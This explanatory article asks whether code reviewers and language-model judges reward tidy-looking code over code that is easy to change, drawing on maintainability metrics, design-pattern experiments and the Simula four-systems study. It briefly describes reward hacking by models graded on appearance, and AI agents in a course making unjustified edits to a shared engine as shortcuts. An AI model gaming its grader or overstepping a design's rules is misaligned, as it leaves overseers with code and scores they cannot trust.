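# Do reviewers and model judges reward code that looks clean over code that is maintainable?

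## What "clean" and "maintainable" mean, and how each is measured

Software maintenance is the work of changing a program once people depend on it. Programmers fix faults, add features and adapt the program to new environments, and over the years this usually costs more than writing the program in the first place. Most teams therefore have a second person review new code before merging it. Reviewers usually call code "clean" when they find it tidy. The term has no standard definition, but it covers good names and consistent formatting, and often small functions, separate layers and well-known designs.

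Code that people call clean isn't necessarily easy to change. The distinction matters more now that language models write a large share of new code and also grade it, because a model trained on grades for appearance could learn to write code that only looks clean. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, reviewed 109 papers on the quality of generated code and held two workshops with people from industry. The practitioners gave the highest priority to maintainability and readability, but more of the papers dealt with security (33.6%) than with maintainability (17.2%) or readability (12.9%).

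### Appearance, understanding and ease of change

A surface signal is a feature that a reader can see without working out what the code does, such as naming, comments, formatting or length. A structural signal is a visible design choice, such as an abstraction layer (which hides details behind simpler operations), an interface (which lists the operations that each of several classes must provide) or a named design pattern (a standard solution to a common design problem). These choices can make later changes easier or harder. Code smells are patterns that programmers take as signs of poor design, such as a very large class or the same logic in two places.

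Börstler, Bennin and colleagues asked 34 developers, programming teachers and students to bring code they considered good or bad and explain why. Participants most often cited readability and structure as marks of quality, and most often named comprehensibility as the benefit these provide. The researchers concluded that several of the properties participants cared about most lack clear definitions and are hard to measure.

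"Readable" can refer to an opinion or to a result. Perceived readability is how easy people say code is to read, while comprehension is how well they understand it, which experimenters measure by correct answers or completed tasks and by the time they take. The data sets in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) contain both kinds of measure. One is whether a person claims to understand a snippet, and another is how many of three questions about it the person answers correctly. Times in the same data run from 3 to 1,649 seconds, and much of that spread comes from differences between people. Experiments that compare perceived readability with comprehension have found that they often diverge.

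The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 defines maintainability by how effectively and efficiently the "intended maintainers" can modify a product. arc42, a project on documenting software architecture, lists the 2023 wording alongside other definitions. One, from 1978, is the effort required to locate and fix an error in a working program. Another is the time needed to make specified changes. *Maintainability*, a reference page on this family of standards, divides the property into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. Modifiability there includes changing a system without introducing defects, so a quick change that breaks something else does not count as an easy one.

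None of these definitions mentions names, comments or patterns. The phrase "intended maintainers" also makes maintainability depend on who maintains the code, since code can be easy for the team that wrote it and hard for a newcomer. The final draft of the ISO/IEC standard (2023) is mostly a vocabulary, with nine characteristics of quality, and leaves the measures to companion documents. Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007) had complained that its predecessor offered no agreed set of source code measures. For an experiment, maintainability can be defined as how easily and safely people can understand and change code later, measured by the time they take and the errors they make when changing it.

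### What a reviewer does and what a model judge does

On most shared projects, a programmer submits a proposed change as a pull request, which others review before it is merged into the main code. The reviewer reads the difference between the old code and the new, often with a description and test results, and then comments, asks for revisions or approves. A maintainer, a developer responsible for the project, decides what to merge. Börstler and colleagues cite a study of Google which found that the company introduced code review chiefly to make code easier to understand and maintain. But reviewers judge maintainability before anyone has had to modify the new code, so they are predicting how easy it will be to change.

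A model judge is a language model used to score code or to choose between versions of it. In the simplest setup, the prompt contains the task and one program, and the model returns a number, say from 1 to 10. The numbers have no fixed meaning, so a 7 from one model may be a 5 from another. Asking the model to choose between two programs avoids this problem, but the order in which they appear can affect its choice, so a careful tester runs each pair in both orders.

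A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade code. It makes the grounds for a score explicit, but it can also build in a preference. If one criterion is "uses suitable abstractions", a judge that applies it faithfully will reward that structure whether or not it makes the code easier to change. Model judges also make errors of their own. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that edits as small as renaming variables can shift their scores.

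Developers can use these scores to select among a model's answers or as the reward in training. In best-of-n selection, a program draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

### Metrics computed from the text of the code

Opinions are slow to collect, so researchers and tool makers have long tried to compute quality directly. A static analyser is a program that reports rule violations or computes metrics without running the code. The following example, a Python function, adds up the discounts due on an order: 5% for members, 10% for a coupon and 8% for twenty items or more.

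```python
def discount(order):
    rate = 0
    if order.member:
        rate += 5
    if order.coupon:
        rate += 10
    if order.quantity >= 20:
        rate += 8
    return rate
```

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. Draw the function as blocks of code joined by arrows, with E arrows and N blocks, and the value is

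M = E − N + 2

The discount function has nine arrows and seven blocks, so M = 4. For ordinary code, a shortcut is to count the decisions and add one.

Cognitive complexity is a newer metric that the company SonarSource designed to measure how hard code is to understand. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) summarize its rules in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*. Shorthand that combines several statements into one adds nothing to the score. Each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, adds one, plus one more for each level of nesting around it. The three conditions in the discount function come one after another, so they score 3. Nested inside each other, they would score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while the cyclomatic complexity would stay at 4.

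The Maintainability Index rolls several metrics into one number:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 M − 16.2 ln L

Here M is the cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines of code, and V is the Halstead volume, a measure of code size equal to the total number of symbols multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different symbols. If keywords, operators, punctuation, names and literal values all count as symbols, the discount function has 37 symbols, 21 of them different, and its volume is 37 × 4.39 = 162.5. With nine lines of code, the function has an index of 171 − 26.5 − 0.9 − 35.6 = 108.0.

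Microsoft's programming tool Visual Studio uses a rescaled version of the index, which multiplies the original score by 100/171 and replaces negative results with zero (*Maintainability Index Range and Meaning*, 2007). On this scale, the discount function scores 63. Visual Studio shows scores of 20 or more in green. Microsoft set this threshold low so that it could be confident a red mark indicated a problem.

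Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, traces the formula's constants to work in the early 1990s on Hewlett-Packard systems written in C and Pascal. Engineers rated the maintainability of each system from 1 to 100, and the researchers looked for the combination of metrics that best reproduced the ratings. The formula therefore approximates some engineers' opinions of a small number of programs. Nobody fitted it to the effort that changes required. Tool vendors then used the same constants for quite different languages.

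### How well the metrics hold up

Van Deursen's other main objection is that every metric in the index grows with the length of the code. The calculation in Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025) supports this. Across 730,000 Java methods, a formula that uses only lines of code came within 10% of the full index for 99.7% of them. For the nine-line discount function, the same formula gives about 106 and the full index gives 108, even though the formula was fitted to Java.

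A shorter function therefore gets a better Maintainability Index almost automatically, which can mislead anyone comparing authors. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) paired each of 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that language models had written from the same description. The models' functions were about half as long, with a mean of 6.56 lines against 12.76 in Python, and their index was higher in every language, by roughly 7 to 10 points out of 100. Improta and colleagues think the models' code was shorter partly because it left out error handling, edge cases and input checks, and they do not treat its higher index as a sign of better engineering. Some of the models' code also had more conspicuous surface signals, such as longer names. ChatGPT's names for Python functions averaged 17.6 characters, against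 13.7 for the human ones.

The researchers then ran static analysers over all the code and tested whether the complexity metrics correlated with the number of defects the analysers reported. For human-written Java, the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was about 0.49 for cyclomatic complexity and −0.51 for the Maintainability Index. These correlations shrank to 0.13 and −0.01 when the researchers controlled for size, in effect comparing code of equal length. For security findings, no metric's correlation exceeded 0.21 in either direction. A few associations remained in particular subsets of the code, including one in the opposite direction from what the metric is meant to show. In Python from the model DeepSeek-Coder, a higher Maintainability Index went with more warnings about the design of functions and classes (0.49), apparently because the model produced simple scaffolding with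 little in it.

The outcome in that study is a count of analyser warnings, which is not a close measure of the effort needed to change code, and the models are old by 2026 standards. The models' age matters less for validity, because the correlations collapsed in the human-written code too.

Researchers disagree about which code metrics predict maintenance problems. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) describes a line of work according to which size is the only metric with any predictive value, and other metrics are useful only as far as they correlate with size. According to *Evidence is All We Need* (2024), other researchers reply that this is true for whole files and classes, but that cyclomatic complexity does predict maintenance problems for single methods.

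Structural metrics have done no better than size-related ones when checked against real changes. In *Revisiting Inter-Class Maintainability Indicators*, Gregor, Schnappinger and Pretschner tested twelve metrics of inheritance, coupling (how much classes depend on one another) and duplicated code on the histories of three large Java projects totalling over a million lines. For each maintenance task, they computed the metrics just before work began and then counted the lines that developers revised. All twelve metrics correlated positively with effort in some periods and negatively in others, and none had more than a moderate correlation over a project's whole history. Revised lines are a rough measure of effort, since some take much longer to write than others. Even so, the changing signs make it hard to trust a general rule such as "less coupling makes code easier to change".

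The evidence that metrics track understanding is slightly stronger. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which none of 121 metrics captured how well developers understood code, though a reanalysis of the same data found small correlations. Their own study pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets from ten earlier experiments. Cognitive complexity, the best-supported metric of the group, correlated with how long people needed and how hard they rated the code. Results for the correctness of their answers were mixed, so the metric is a weaker guide to whether readers have understood the code correctly.

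### One discount calculator, written twice

The same calculator can be written more elaborately, with an interface, three classes and a factory, which is code that creates objects for the rest of the program.

```python
class Discount:                      # the interface
    def rate(self, order):
        raise NotImplementedError

class MemberDiscount(Discount):
    def rate(self, order):
        return 5 if order.member else 0

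class CouponDiscount(Discount):
    def rate(self, order):
        return 10 if order.coupon else 0

class BulkDiscount(Discount):
    def rate(self, order):
        return 8 if order.quantity >= 20 else 0

class DiscountFactory:
    def create_all(self):
        return [kind() for kind in Discount.__subclasses__()]
```

The factory finds every class built on the interface and creates one object of each. If the checkout and the invoice both need the total discount, each can call `discount(order)` in the version with the short function. In the version with classes, each gets the objects from the factory and adds up their rates, which gives customers the same price.

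The classes score somewhat better on the metrics. None of their methods has a cyclomatic complexity above 2, compared with 4 for the short function, although the five methods total 9. The `rate` method of `MemberDiscount` scores 81 on Microsoft's scale, compared with 63 for the short function, mostly because the method is two lines long. A reviewer might praise the separation of concerns or question the use of five classes for three additions.

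Now the shop makes two requests. It wants a fourth discount, for students, and it wants to cap the combined discount at 15%.

| Request | Short function | Interface, classes and factory |
|---|---|---|
| Add a student discount | 1 edit: a new branch in the function | No edits to existing code; 1 new class |
| Cap the combined discount | 1 edit: the return line | 2 edits: the sum in the checkout and the sum in the invoice |

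Which version is more maintainable depends on the change requested. The classes make the student discount easier to add, since the programmer writes a new class and leaves working code alone. The cap is easier to add to the short function, because no discount class has the combined total and the programmer would have to find every place that adds up the rates. If the programmer misses the invoice, customers will be billed a different amount from the one they saw at the checkout.

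Small details also affect how easy the code is to change. If the factory held a hand-written list of classes, as many do, the student discount would need a new class and an edit to the list, and the advantage would be gone. If the class version added everything up in one shared function, the cap would also need only one edit, in that function. All these variants have an interface, some classes and a factory, so they give a reader the same structural signal even though the same changes require different amounts of editing.

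Counting edits is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out the time a programmer spends finding the right place to edit and the mistakes made on the way. A maintenance outcome is the time, effort and errors involved in a change that somebody actually made, whereas a reviewer's or model's preference for one version is a judgement. The two are easy to confuse because measures of maintainability are often fitted to judgements or tested against them. The Maintainability Index was originally fitted to engineers' ratings, and *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) compares metrics and machine-learning predictors with human assessments of maintainability. A predictor that matches such assessments very well can still reproduce all their mistakes.

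To test whether reviewers and model judges prefer code that looks clean to code that is maintainable, a study would need versions of a program that behave identically but differ in their surface or structural signals. Otherwise, judges might prefer one version because it works better. The people or models judging each version should not know what changes are coming. The study would also need to measure the effort required to make several later changes to each version, since a single change can favour either design. Most studies have collected either judgements or effort measurements, and few have collected both for the same code.

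## Programmers changing code with and without design patterns

In 1997, researchers in Germany timed programmers as they changed two versions of the same program, which behaved identically but had different designs. The researchers did not ask anyone to judge the code beforehand.

The designs differed in their use of design patterns. *Design Patterns*, by Gamma, Helm and colleagues, proposed patterns as a way to record design experience. Many patterns let programmers add functions without editing old code, but they also add classes and make the paths through the program less direct. If nobody ever needs the flexibility, the added complexity may bring no benefit.

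### Two experiments on the same four programs

Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (2001), in *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance Comparing Design Patterns to Simpler Solutions*, tested design patterns where a simpler design would do. They used four small C++ programs, each in a pattern version and a simpler version that provided only what the program required. The pattern versions were 3% to 26% longer, and the longest had 682 lines.

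The participants were 29 software engineers at a Munich company, with an average of 4.1 years of professional experience. About half already knew something about patterns. Everyone worked on all four programs, two in each version. They did two programs on the first morning, took a course on design patterns, and did the other two on the second afternoon. They worked from printed listings and wrote their changes by hand, with no time limit. The researchers recorded how many minutes each task took and checked whether the solution met the requirements.

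Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues (2004), in *A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs Designed with and without Design Patterns*, repeated the experiment in Norway with 44 paid participants (39 professionals from eleven companies and five students). They used the same programs, course and teacher, but this time participants worked at a computer and had to get their changes to compile and run. Software saved the code at every compilation so the researchers could follow each attempt. They graded the solutions from 1 to 5 and discarded the data of five people, four of whom knew too little C++ to do the tasks.

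The table gives average minutes for the main programming task on each program, with the pattern version first and the simpler version second.

| Pattern and task | Prechelt and colleagues, before course | After course | Vokáč and colleagues, before course | After course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorator: add error correction | 27.5 / 46.5 | 29.8 / 45.9 | 65 / 63 | 33 / 69 |
| Observer: show a second display | 46.6 / 18.5 | 20.0 / 16.2 | 22 / 14 | 14 / 26 |
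| Visitor: evaluate a formula | 47.1 / 52.2 | 42.4 / 29.5 | 108 / 129 | 99 / 86 |
| Abstract Factory: add a plotter | 40.5 / 36.4 | 33.5 / 28.1 | 78 / 91 | 127 / 105 |

These averages include wrong solutions. Each comes from roughly six to eleven people, so one slow participant can shift it noticeably.

### Where a pattern saved work

The Decorator program sends data over a communication channel, with optional logging, compression and encryption. The simpler version is a single class that switches each option on or off with a flag. In the Decorator version each option is a separate class that wraps around the channel. A sketch of the two designs in Python, leaving out logging, looks like this:

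```python
# Simpler version: one class with a flag for each option
class Channel:
    def send(self, data):
        if self.compress:
            data = compress(data)
        if self.encrypt:
            data = encrypt(data)
        self.line.send(data)

    def receive(self):
        data = self.line.receive()
        if self.encrypt:
            data = decrypt(data)
        if self.compress:
            data = decompress(data)
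        return data

# Decorator version: one class for each option
class Encrypted:
    def __init__(self, inner):
        self.inner = inner

    def send(self, data):
        self.inner.send(encrypt(data))

    def receive(self):
        return decrypt(self.inner.receive())

channel = Compressed(Encrypted(Line()))
```

Suppose a programmer has to add error correction, which should come after encryption when sending and before decryption when receiving. In the simpler version, the programmer adds one branch at the end of `send` and another before the existing branches in `receive`, and misplacing either one breaks the channel. In the Decorator version, the programmer writes one new class, modelled on `Encrypted`, and doesn't change the existing classes.

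In the Munich experiment, this change took an average of 28.8 minutes with the Decorator pattern and 46.2 minutes without it. Thirteen of the 15 people who worked on the simpler version made errors, while nobody who worked on the Decorator version did.

Whoever assembles the channel still has to get the order right, as in the last line of the sketch. When Prechelt and colleagues asked participants to create a channel with compression and encryption, those using the Decorator version took 6.4 minutes, and six of 14 got it wrong. Those using the simpler version took three minutes and made no mistakes. The researchers point out that a small helper function for creating channels would remove this disadvantage.

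The Norwegian results for Decorator were similar once participants had taken the course. The two versions took about the same time to extend before the course, but afterwards the pattern version took less than half as long as the other version. Every participant who extended the Decorator version, before or after the course, produced a fully correct solution. Before the course, participants took longer to trace the program's behaviour and assemble a channel with the pattern (33 minutes, against 15 without it), but this gap had almost gone afterwards.

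Observer gave less consistent results. The program sends a stream of stock trades to one or more displays. In the Observer version, displays register with the data source, which updates everything on its list, so adding a display takes a single call such as `ticker.subscribe(VolumeDisplay())`. In the simpler version, the programmer adds a variable for the new display and a call to update it. Either edit is tiny, and most of the work is finding out how data reach the displays. The simpler code names each display where it is updated, while the Observer code updates whatever is on the list, so a reader must look elsewhere to learn which displays those are.

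Before the course, engineers in Munich took two and a half times as long with Observer as without it, and they were still slower with it after the course. Prechelt and colleagues concluded that the pattern could be harmful in a program like this. In Norway, by contrast, participants who had taken the course were almost twice as fast with Observer. Most of the pattern's disadvantage before the course came from one person who did not recognise the mechanism and built an equivalent one from scratch. When Vokáč and colleagues analysed the older data with their own statistical method, the results of the two experiments still differed.

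The Observer pattern did better in both experiments when a task needed its flexibility. In Munich, participants had to make it possible to add displays while the program was running. The Observer version could already do this, so participants who had it only needed to notice. They took 15.3 minutes, compared with 21.4 for those with the simpler version, though the researchers called the comparison unfair. In Norway, the task was to let the user choose the displays, and after the course it took 15 minutes with Observer and 50 without. Two participants who got stuck on C++ syntax inflated the 50-minute figure, but nobody who started from the simpler version built a mechanism that would easily accept another display.

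### Where a pattern cost work

The third program stores logical formulas such as "a and b" as a tree, and can print them in two styles. Participants had to add a function that works out whether a formula is true. In the simpler version, each kind of formula has its own methods. The Visitor pattern collects the code for each operation in a separate class:

```python
# Simpler version: the operation is a method of the formula
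class And:
    def evaluate(self, values):
        return all(part.evaluate(values) for part in self.parts)

# Visitor version: the operation has a class of its own
class And:
    def accept(self, visitor):
        return visitor.visit_and(self)

class Evaluator:
    def visit_and(self, formula):
        return all(part.accept(self) for part in formula.parts)
```

In theory, the Visitor version should be easier to extend, because the programmer writes one new class instead of adding a method to every formula class. But someone reading the Visitor code has to jump from `accept` in the formula to `visit_and` in the evaluator and back to `accept` for each part, at every level of the tree. In the simpler version, a formula's `evaluate` method calls `evaluate` directly on each of its parts.

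In Munich, participants who had taken the course needed 42.4 minutes with Visitor and 29.5 minutes without it. Before the course there was no significant difference, and Prechelt and colleagues summed up the effect as neutral. They suspected that untrained participants had imitated the existing code without working out what it did.

Vokáč and colleagues found a much clearer disadvantage, mostly in correctness. After the course, solutions to this task averaged 3.0 out of 5 with Visitor and 4.6 without. Although the program contained two documented examples of the pattern, most participants added methods directly to the formula classes instead of using it. Only four of ten used Visitor after the course, and one of those four succeeded. The minutes in the table therefore mostly show how long people took to work around the pattern. Many participants also struggled with the recursion (code that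 calls itself on smaller parts of the data) in both versions, so Visitor wasn't the only obstacle.

Abstract Factory made the least difference. The fourth program draws shapes on several kinds of output device, and participants added a plotter. The pattern version has a separate class to create shapes for each device, while the simpler version has one class with a branch for each device. Both versions need the same new drawing code. Participants in Munich were slightly faster with the simpler version, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. In Norway the times were inconclusive, but solutions written before the course were more correct with the pattern (5.0 against 3.7). Participants who had taken the course were slower with this pattern than those who hadn't, possibly because the short course encouraged them to use a pattern they only half understood.

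### What later replications added

Experiments like these need many programmers, so in 2011 several universities agreed to run the experiment separately and pool their data, as Freie Universität Berlin's *Replication of "PatMain"* describes. They used two of the four programs, the ones with the Decorator and Abstract Factory patterns.

Results from single sites could be weak. In *Design Patterns in Software Maintenace* [sic], Juristo and Vegas report that the Madrid site had eight master's students and lost the data of both members of one group. They measured time but not correctness, and some students were interrupted while working. Several of the recorded times for programming tasks are under ten seconds. The results did not agree with those of the original experiment, but data like these provide little evidence about patterns. Researchers at Brigham Young University partly confirmed and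 partly contradicted the original results. They wrote that the patterns question "remains wide open", according to FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

*A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment Using Moderator Variables* (Krein, Prechelt and colleagues, 2016) pooled data from four new university sites with data from the earlier experiments, for 126 participants in all. The effect of patterns varied by site, and much of the variation was associated with developers' experience and knowledge of the patterns. Decorator was better than the simpler design for developers with at least some prior knowledge of the pattern. Abstract Factory was mostly equivalent to the simpler design, and developers needed more knowledge or experience to benefit from it.

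The best-supported result is that Decorator helps maintainers who know the pattern. The two experiments with professionals led to opposite conclusions about Observer, and the joint replication retested neither Observer nor Visitor. On Visitor, the two experiments disagree less than their summaries suggest, because the Munich engineers were also slower with it after they had taken the course.

### SOLID principles and what people think of them

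Patterns are specific designs, while SOLID is a set of five more general principles. Each class should have one responsibility, and programmers should be able to extend it without editing it. A subclass should work wherever its parent does, no class should have to depend on operations it doesn't use, and code should depend on abstractions instead of particular implementations.

Cabral, Villamizar and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of SOLID Design Principles on Machine Learning Code Understanding*, tested the SOLID design principles with 64 data science students and 36 professional data scientists. They used code from a system that warns oil refineries when they are likely to emit strong odours. The original code loaded the data, trained a model and evaluated it in a plain sequence of steps. They rewrote it with abstract classes for each step and a controller to run them.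 They showed 48 people the new version and 52 the original, and reported that SOLID improved both understanding and maintainability.

The experiment measured only opinions, however. Participants rated how easy the code was to understand, from "very hard" to "very easy", and how far they agreed with statements about its design. One statement was that it "was easy to extend the behavior of the software", but the researchers had made the extension themselves. Participants did not change the code, and no question tested whether they understood it.

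The results are useful as evidence about opinions. Across all participants, the SOLID group rated the code as easier to understand by 0.43 to 0.74 standard deviations, depending on the principle. For two of the principles, this difference was not statistically significant at either university. The groups differed far more, by 1.42 to 1.88 standard deviations, on whether responsibilities were clear and single and operations were properly separated. The original code had no classes separated in this way, so these answers mainly show that people noticed the structure.

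In the study's third scenario, the program had to run several models instead of one, which required a change to the controller. Two participants who had seen the SOLID version objected that the controller was less independent of the models than the questionnaire implied. Cabral and colleagues considered this a slight misreading, because the question was about swapping models once the controller could handle a list. But the two participants had noticed a change that the first abstraction didn't make easy, like the cap on the combined discount in the calculator example.

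### Design rules for code written by language models

In *Design Rules for LLM-Generated Code*, an MIT master's thesis, Lawrence (2025) asks whether language models break design principles in ways that cause bugs and make software harder to extend. The case study uses RealWorld, a collection of versions of one social media application written in different languages and frameworks. Lawrence added a version built with concept design, a strict method that divides an application into self-contained units, each with its own purpose. An AI agent then extended the application in three phases of increasing complexity, and a human programmer reviewed the code, classified the bugs and fixed them.

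The thesis abstract states no finding, so it is useful here for its method. Lawrence counts faults in changes that an agent made, which is much closer to measuring maintainability than rating the starting code would be. But if design violations and bugs tend to appear together, the harder extensions may have caused both.

Related work shows why advocates of concept design expect it to help. Its units, called concepts, cannot refer to one another, and separate rules called synchronizations connect them. *What You See Is What It Does* (2025) describes two versions of the server side of a RealWorld application, the first written by hand and the second generated by a language model. The model generated each concept using only material about that concept, and almost all of these steps succeeded on the first attempt.

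Keeping agents to the rules was harder. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) describes a university course in which students used the method with AI agents. The agents sometimes edited the shared engine that runs the concepts, as a shortcut to behaviour that belonged in a concept or a synchronization. None of these edits was justified, and in every case there was a simpler solution inside a concept. Both accounts show that models can write code in this structure, but neither shows how much effort the structure saves, because neither compares later changes with those to a conventional design.

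### Do small experiments understate the value of abstraction?

Defenders of abstraction can object that the programs in the experiments were too small. Hiding details saves little in the stock ticker because a participant can read all 300 lines, but nobody can read a million lines before making a change. Jackson and Meng (2026), in *challenges of AI-based software development*, argue that when the structure of code matches the structure of its functions, programmers can easily tell where to make a change. That benefit should grow with the size of the system.

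The participants also had only two or three tasks in which to make up for the effort of learning a pattern, whereas a team that learns one may use it for years. Prechelt and colleagues deliberately left unexpected requirements out of their experiment. Because such requirements are common in practice, they advised using a pattern when in doubt. An O'Reilly book chapter that reviews the experiments also concludes that easier maintenance justified the overhead of patterns in most cases.

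"Most cases" depends on which tasks the researchers chose, and Decorator shows how much. In Munich the pattern saved 17.4 minutes when someone added an option and cost 3.4 minutes when someone assembled a channel. If a fraction p of future jobs are additions and the rest are assemblies, Decorator saves time overall when

17.4p > 3.4(1 − p)

which means that p must be greater than about 0.16, or one job in six. In a real library, people might assemble channels every week and add an option once a year, and the pattern would then lose. With a helper function for assembling channels, it would win again. The calculation leaves out mistakes and the time needed to learn the pattern.

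Small experiments can also make patterns look more helpful than they are. Prechelt and colleagues acknowledge that real changes rarely centre on one pattern as closely as their tasks did, and that real programs often have poorer documentation. A large system may contain many interacting patterns, and a maintainer then has to follow several indirect paths at once. Vokáč and colleagues expected program size to change how large the effects are but probably not their direction, though they tested no large programs. The structural metrics that Gregor and colleagues tested on large projects had no such stable direction.

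The objection about size is therefore a good reason not to reject abstraction based on these experiments. It doesn't show that a particular abstraction in a large system is worth having, because a layer built for the wrong change hinders more people in a bigger system.

### What a reviewer can infer from a pattern

A reviewer who recognises a design pattern can tell which changes it confines to one part of the code. With Decorator, adding an option will probably take one new class, but whoever assembles the objects will have to know what order to put them in. With Visitor, a new operation goes in one place, but a new kind of formula means editing every existing visitor. The reviewer can compare these effects with the changes the project is likely to need, but the pattern alone is not evidence that the code is easier to change in general.

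It also matters who will maintain the code. A reviewer who knows Visitor well may find the design obvious, while the people who inherit it may work around it, as most of the Norwegian participants did. Comments that point out the patterns in a program can help a little. *Documenting Design Patterns in Code Eases Program Maintenance* (Prechelt, Unger and Philippsen, 1997) found that they can speed up changes. In a similar experiment by Prechelt, Unger and Schmidt with 22 people from a university course, the comments appeared to make the work faster and less error-prone on one task, but the results for the other were inconclusive.

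A pattern may suggest that a programmer thought about future changes, but it is weaker evidence of this when a language model wrote the code, because models produce patterns on request. *Can we force LLMs to generate the code we really want?*, a University of Gothenburg research blog post, describes an experiment in which Llama 3.3 used Singleton, a pattern that limits a class to one object, every time it was instructed to. The instruction also raised the share of functional tests its code passed by 34 percentage points, but those tests checked what the code did when it was written, not how easily it could be changed later. Some systems, such as MaintainCoder, deliberately use patterns to make generated code easier to maintain. The most direct check for a reviewer is to take a change the project is likely to need and trace which parts of the code it would touch.

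## Developers' ratings tested against comprehension and the effort of change

The experiments with design patterns measured the effort of changing code, but nobody had judged the code beforehand. Researchers at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway had two experts assess how easy four systems would be to develop further, then measured the effort professional programmers needed to change them.

### Four systems built to one specification

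In 2003, Simula invited bids for a web application to track its research studies. It hired four Norwegian consultancies, and each independently built the complete system from the same specification, at prices from about €18,000 to €61,000. All four systems were mostly in Java, had three layers and offered nearly the same functions, but their designs differed greatly. System C had 24 classes and system B had 162.

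In *Assessment of Software System Evolvability* (Anda, 2007), two experienced Java consultants reviewed the code. They worked separately and chose their own criteria, which were similar. Anda lists eleven. Two of these, naming and comments, are surface signals, and several are structural, such as the division into three layers, encapsulation (keeping a class's data private) and inheritance. System A was satisfactory on all eleven criteria, D on eight, B on two, and C only on its use of class libraries.

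Anda also ranked the systems by their classes' size, coupling and cohesion (how closely the methods of a class belong together). On these metrics, D came first, A and B were roughly level, and C came last because its classes were large and tightly connected. The experts also put C last, but they did not put D first.

In 2007 Simula changed its web platform, and the four systems stopped working. The next year it hired six programmers from two companies, one Czech and one Polish, after a skills test with 65 candidates. Each programmer made the same three changes to one system and then to another. Two of the changes adapted the system to the new platform, and the third added reports that users could configure.

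*Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability* (Yamashita and Counsell, 2012) compared the earlier rankings with the results. The programmers took about twice as long with their first system as with their second, when they could reuse what they had learned and written. The comparison therefore covers only each programmer's first system, leaving six observations: two each for A and C, and one each for B and D.

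| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of Java code | 7,937 | 14,549 | 7,208 | 8,293 |
| Experts' criteria met, out of 11 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Code smells found by tools | 111 | 161 | 44 | 97 |
| Average hours for the three changes | 83.6 | 130.8 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Defects introduced (weighted) | 15 | 21 | 9.5 | 10 |

System C met one of the experts' eleven criteria, yet it took the fewest hours to change and had the fewest new defects. System A, which met all eleven, came third.

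### What the experts got right

The experts correctly judged D to be good and B to be too complex for the job. The programmer who worked on B agreed that the designer "overdid it with a complicated framework with lots of layers". The programmer also had trouble finding the right places to edit because the logic was spread over many classes.

The experts ranked C wrongly, but their written assessment said that small changes to it might be easy and that large extensions were unrealistic. The three changes were small to medium-sized, so they tested only the prediction about small changes, which held. The programmers described C as messy but easy to learn because there was so little of it, though they lost time to bugs in one large class that contained most of the logic. Part of the mismatch between the ranking and the maintenance results arises because Anda had asked the experts to consider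 how the designs would fare in a larger system and over a longer period.

System A's result is harder to interpret. Its programmers complained of duplicated code and of classes that did jobs unrelated to their names, problems to which the experts had apparently given little weight. However, one programmer needed 57 hours and the other 110, so one slow programmer could explain A's third place. Sjøberg and colleagues, in the study of code smells described below, used both rounds of work and counted only the time spent in the systems' files. After they adjusted for the order in which people worked, the averages were 17 hours for C, 24 for A, 28 for D and 39 for B, which puts A ahead of D. In both calculations, C took the least time to change and B the most.

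Yamashita and Counsell sorted the systems into high, medium and low maintainability and found that the experts had placed two of the four correctly. Even that score depends on how Yamashita and Counsell merged the experts' opinions. One expert cared more about size and simplicity and ranked B last, while the other cared more about object-oriented principles and ranked C last. Yamashita and Counsell's combined order puts B last, but Anda's puts C last, and with Anda's order only D would match the outcome.

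The number of code smells did better, placing three of the four systems correctly. It may have worked mainly as a measure of size, since seven of the twelve smells were more common in longer classes. When Yamashita and Counsell divided the number of smells by the lines of code, system B looked best and none of the four systems was placed correctly. They still considered expert judgement the most useful approach, because the experts could say that one system suited small changes and another suited large ones.

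Four systems and six observations are too few to show how accurate experts are in general, but they do show one way a good review can mislead. Both experts ranked the untidy system C below A and D, but the first changes Simula needed were small enough that C, a short program, had the advantage despite its poor design.

### Code smells and hours of work

Four systems are too few for much statistical analysis, but they contained 379 Java files. *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the smells in a file predicted how long programmers spent on it. Two commercial tools detected twelve types of smell before the work began, and an editor plug-in recorded the time programmers spent on each file. The programmers modified 298 files and did not know that the study was about smells.

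Three of the smells matter most for the results. A method has Feature Envy when it uses another class's data more than its own class's data. A God Class has too many of a system's responsibilities. A class has Refused Bequest when it does not need everything it inherits.

The full statistical model has roughly this form, with a separate coefficient a for each smell:

log(time) = developer + system + round + a · log(smells) + b · log(file size) + c · log(changes)

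"Round" means whether this was the programmer's first or second system, and "changes" is the number of times a programmer saved a new version of the file to the shared code. Sjøberg and colleagues added the terms in stages. A positive coefficient means that files with the smell took longer.

| Terms in the model | Variation in time explained | Feature Envy | God Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, system and round | 15% | | |
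| The same plus twelve smells | 36% | 0.72 (p < 0.001) | 1.4 (p = 0.002) |
| The same plus file size | 42% | 0.37 (p = 0.04) | 0.71 (p = 0.10) |
| The same plus number of changes | 58% | 0.02 (p = 0.90) | 0.57 (p = 0.12) |
| All of the above except the smells | 58% | | |

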